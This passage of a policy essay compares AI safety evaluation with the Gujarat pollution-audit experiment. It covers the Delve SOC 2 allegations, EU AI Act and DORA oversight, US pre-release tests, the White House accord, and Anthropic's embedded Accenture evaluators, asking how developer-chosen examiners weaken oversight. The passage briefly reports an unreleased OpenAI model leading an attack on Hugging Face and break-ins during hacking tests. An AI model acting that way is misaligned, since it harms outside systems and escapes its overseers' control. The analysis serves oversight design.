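The ordinary auditors' errors mostly favoured the plant, whereas honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the legal limit. The auditors worked for dozens of competing firms that had no need to consult each other, but they all faced the same incentive, which in the terms used for AI safeguards was a common cause of their errors. A firm known for leniency won more business, and a firm that took every measurement had to charge more than its rivals.

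Letting clients choose their auditors can make audits unreliable even if auditors fail independently. Suppose each of ten audit firms has an independent 20% chance of being willing to overlook a violation. A plant assigned one of these firms at random gets a lenient auditor 20% of the time, but a plant that can approach all ten finds at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Requiring two audits would not help much if the plant chose both auditors this way.

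The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every reformed plant got a new auditor, a new source of payment, a higher auditor's fee and surprise checks at the same time, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, the plants could look for lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, the auditors could keep the extra money and report as before.

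There are some clues about which parts of the reform worked. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests the bonus worked, but it began for every reformed audit at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the surprise checks helped. After the colleges rechecked one of an auditor's ordinary plants, that auditor's reports on ordinary plants became more accurate.

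The researchers estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking if it had run longer.

### The accusations against Delve

Software companies face similar audits. In the United States, business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get these reports and other certificates. LiteLLM, whose program attackers compromised in March 2026, had obtained its certificates through Delve.

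That same month, an anonymous employee of a Delve client accused the company of fraud. In *Delve*, deepdelver alleges that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor looked at the evidence, and produced identical reports for all its clients. According to deepdelver, two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months and approved what Delve gave them.

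According to the post, clients only had to accept the ready-made board minutes, ten standard risks and three security incidents that Delve's platform offered. The post also says that a public page listing the client's security measures was available before the client had done any work. The listed measures included practising data recovery and hiring people to try to break in, which deepdelver says never happened.

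Delve first asked this client for $15,000. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security staff try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone toward that test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. A low price does not prove fraud, but in Gujarat, too, the low price of audits was a sign that nobody was doing all the work.

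Delve denies the accusations and, according to deepdelver, blamed "jealous competitors". In its public reply, Delve said that it supplies software and templates, and that independent licensed auditors write the final reports and reach their own opinions. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April 2026. LiteLLM said it would get new certificates through Delve's competitor Vanta and use a different auditor. Both companies had reason to distance themselves from Delve whether or not the accusations were true, so their decisions are only weak evidence that the accusations are true.

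The anonymous author's own company also took part. It did not have time to rewrite the policies, so it adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. A client in this position wants a certificate quickly, the seller wants the sale, and the auditor wants the seller to send it more work. The customers who later rely on the report have no say in the arrangement.

If the accusations are true, Delve's reports had a more direct common cause than the audits in Gujarat, because Delve's clients all received text from one company. Gujarat's auditors each wrote their own false reports under the same pressure. A bank that checked ten software suppliers by reading ten of Delve's reports would have learned little more than from reading one. Even a genuine audit might not have protected LiteLLM, because the attack came through a security scanner that many careful companies used.

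### What the EU makes developers disclose

An honest auditor can still be wrong if the client controls what the auditor sees. In Gujarat, auditors made appointments, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment just for that day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. In AI, most of what regulators and deployers know about a model comes from documents that its developer writes.

The EU's AI Act sets out what developers of general-purpose models must include in these documents. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

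| Who receives it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Its capabilities and limitations, permitted uses, formats of inputs and outputs, and instructions for integrating it |
| The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | On request, technical documentation on design, training and test results |
| The public | A summary of the training data |

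A deployer that only uses a finished product is not entitled to the documents in the first row and depends on the company that built the product for information. Even a deployer that receives them may not learn how the model performed in safety tests, because the Act's minimum list does not include the results. This is a serious gap for a deployer that wants a filter to catch what the developer's safeguards miss.

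The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a general plan for managing severe risks, and a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. The code also gives developers two days to make a first report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only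 the safety chapter and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

The code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer chooses the evaluators, so the code keeps the arrangement that caused problems in Gujarat.

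The AI Office thus begins with the developer's account of its own tests. It can ask for more documents, and if those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. These powers resemble the surprise checks in Gujarat, but auditors there knew that the colleges would repeat one reading in five. The Act does not say how often the AI Office must repeat a developer's tests, and a developer that thinks a repeat is unlikely has less reason to be careful.

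Reports from several developers may also share mistakes if the developers use the same contractor, as four did with Irregular. A regulator who reads only the reports will miss whatever they omit. For example, none of X's annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

### US tests before release

The US government tests some models itself, so the testers' income does not depend on the developer. The current arrangement dates from an executive order of 2 June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation, with the government and companies working together on security.

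*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Companies can submit an advanced model for testing up to 30 days before its public release. In return, the government must protect their trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. The framework's threshold for testing is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models are supposed to be tested.

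The company still controls much of what the government sees, because it decides whether to submit a model. It may also have studied the model for months, while the government gets 30 days at most. If officials have to rely on the company to explain the model, they may start from the same mistaken assumptions as its own testers.

Tests before release also miss models that a company uses only internally. The unreleased OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face in July caused damage during development, so a government test shortly before release would have come too late.

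The framework is less voluntary than it sounds. The government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only ten days after the order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice to release a model. The threat of export controls gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but it may also make them reluctant to volunteer bad news.

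Deployers and the public learn little from these tests. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A deployer may know that the government has tested a model but not what the tests covered. It is reasonable to keep the details of a dangerous capability secret, but the government could publish the kinds of risk it tested for without helping an attacker much.

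### The White House accord

The United States is also turning to private auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection:

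1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else.

The accord covers training, so in principle an auditor could examine a model the company never releases. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

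On 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House's wording is weaker for the board committee, which companies "will aim" to have meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

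The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards have to exist. Each company will write its own standards, whereas financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. An AI auditor might pass a company for meeting its own low standards, and two companies with very different safeguards could both pass.

The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent, a gap Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism is sound. Desai gives the example of a firm that audits controls it helped a developer design. Such a firm would have to criticise its own work. US law restricts which other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but the accord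 has no equivalent rule.

The board committee could correct some of this if its members asked hard questions. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the accounting firm EY, urges boards to oversee AI more actively. But the committee gets its information from the company's own teams and from an auditor the company hired, so it will probably miss any risk that both overlook.

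Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how a private evaluator might work. Eleven days before the accord, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. They will test models and safeguards, watch training and talk to staff, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

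Letting evaluators read internal messages and speak to engineers could solve much of the information problem, because they would not have to depend on a finished report. Someone with that access at OpenAI in June 2026 might have questioned the decision to let a hacking test continue after an alert. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

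The company under evaluation still pays for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says a shared fund or government money would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so a damning report could hurt that work. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

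| Arrangement | Who selects the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits in Gujarat | The plant | The plant | The plant on days arranged in advance |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The same, with surprise checks by others |
| Auditors under the accord | The AI company | The AI company | Not specified |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | About as much as an employee |
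| US tests before release | The government | The government | Models that companies submit |

A shared fund would copy only one of the Gujarat experiment's changes. If AI companies paid into a fund but each still chose its own evaluator, evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient. A closer copy would also assign evaluators at random from an approved list and have another organisation repeat some of their tests.

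Random assignment would be harder in AI because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works, and few firms have the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for industries where auditors have to learn a lot about each client.

Repeating the tests would also be harder for AI. Gujarat's colleges and auditors used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. AI evaluators have no comparable procedures, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Two honest evaluators could disagree because their methods differ, or agree and both be wrong because nobody yet knows how to test for a particular risk.

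The government's AI task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also told companies to report incidents directly when it began work in October (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This will help only with incidents that a company has noticed. Such an order would not have made Anthropic look sooner for the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

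### Direct oversight of shared suppliers

European financial law deals with common causes more directly. Suppose 1,000 banks rent computers from the same cloud provider. Each can ask the provider for a security certificate, but if they all receive the same one, they have checked the provider only once. A single bank doesn't have the power to demand much more and can't see how many others depend on the provider.

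The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, addresses both problems. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to regulators. Regulators can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share. They then decide which suppliers are critical, considering how much a failure would damage the financial system, how important the supplier's customers are and how easily those customers could switch.

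In November 2025, the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets published their first list, with 19 suppliers:

| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and running computer systems | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
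| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion/Digital Realty |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The authorities revise the list every year. The first list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or CrowdStrike. When a bank uses Claude through AWS, the authorities therefore supervise AWS but not Anthropic. An inspector could examine how AWS isolates one customer from another, but would have no power under the Act to examine how Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

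One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier's offices and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Suppliers pay for this oversight through compulsory fees, but they cannot switch to another authority if they dislike the findings. This separates paying for oversight from choosing who does it, as the central fund did in Gujarat.

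A supplier can refuse to follow the authority's non-binding recommendations if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. Such an order is hard to use against the largest suppliers, because moving hundreds of banks to another cloud could cause the kind of disruption the law is supposed to prevent.

Supervision also leaves banks dependent on the shared supplier. If inspectors cut the chance of a serious outage from 2% a year to 1%, all the banks that use the supplier benefit, but any outage that still happens hits all of them together. To keep working through such an outage, a bank also needs a system that does not depend on that supplier. The law requires banks to have plans for leaving suppliers of important services, but a plan that takes months to carry out would not help in an outage that lasts a day.

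A similar law for AI would start with a register of which deployers use which models, filters, gateways and test contractors. With that register, regulators would have known before July 2026 that four developers relied on Irregular, and could have covered all four with one inspection of its network. The EU's financial authorities can already inspect Accenture as a supplier to banks, but that power does not cover Accenture's evaluations of Claude.
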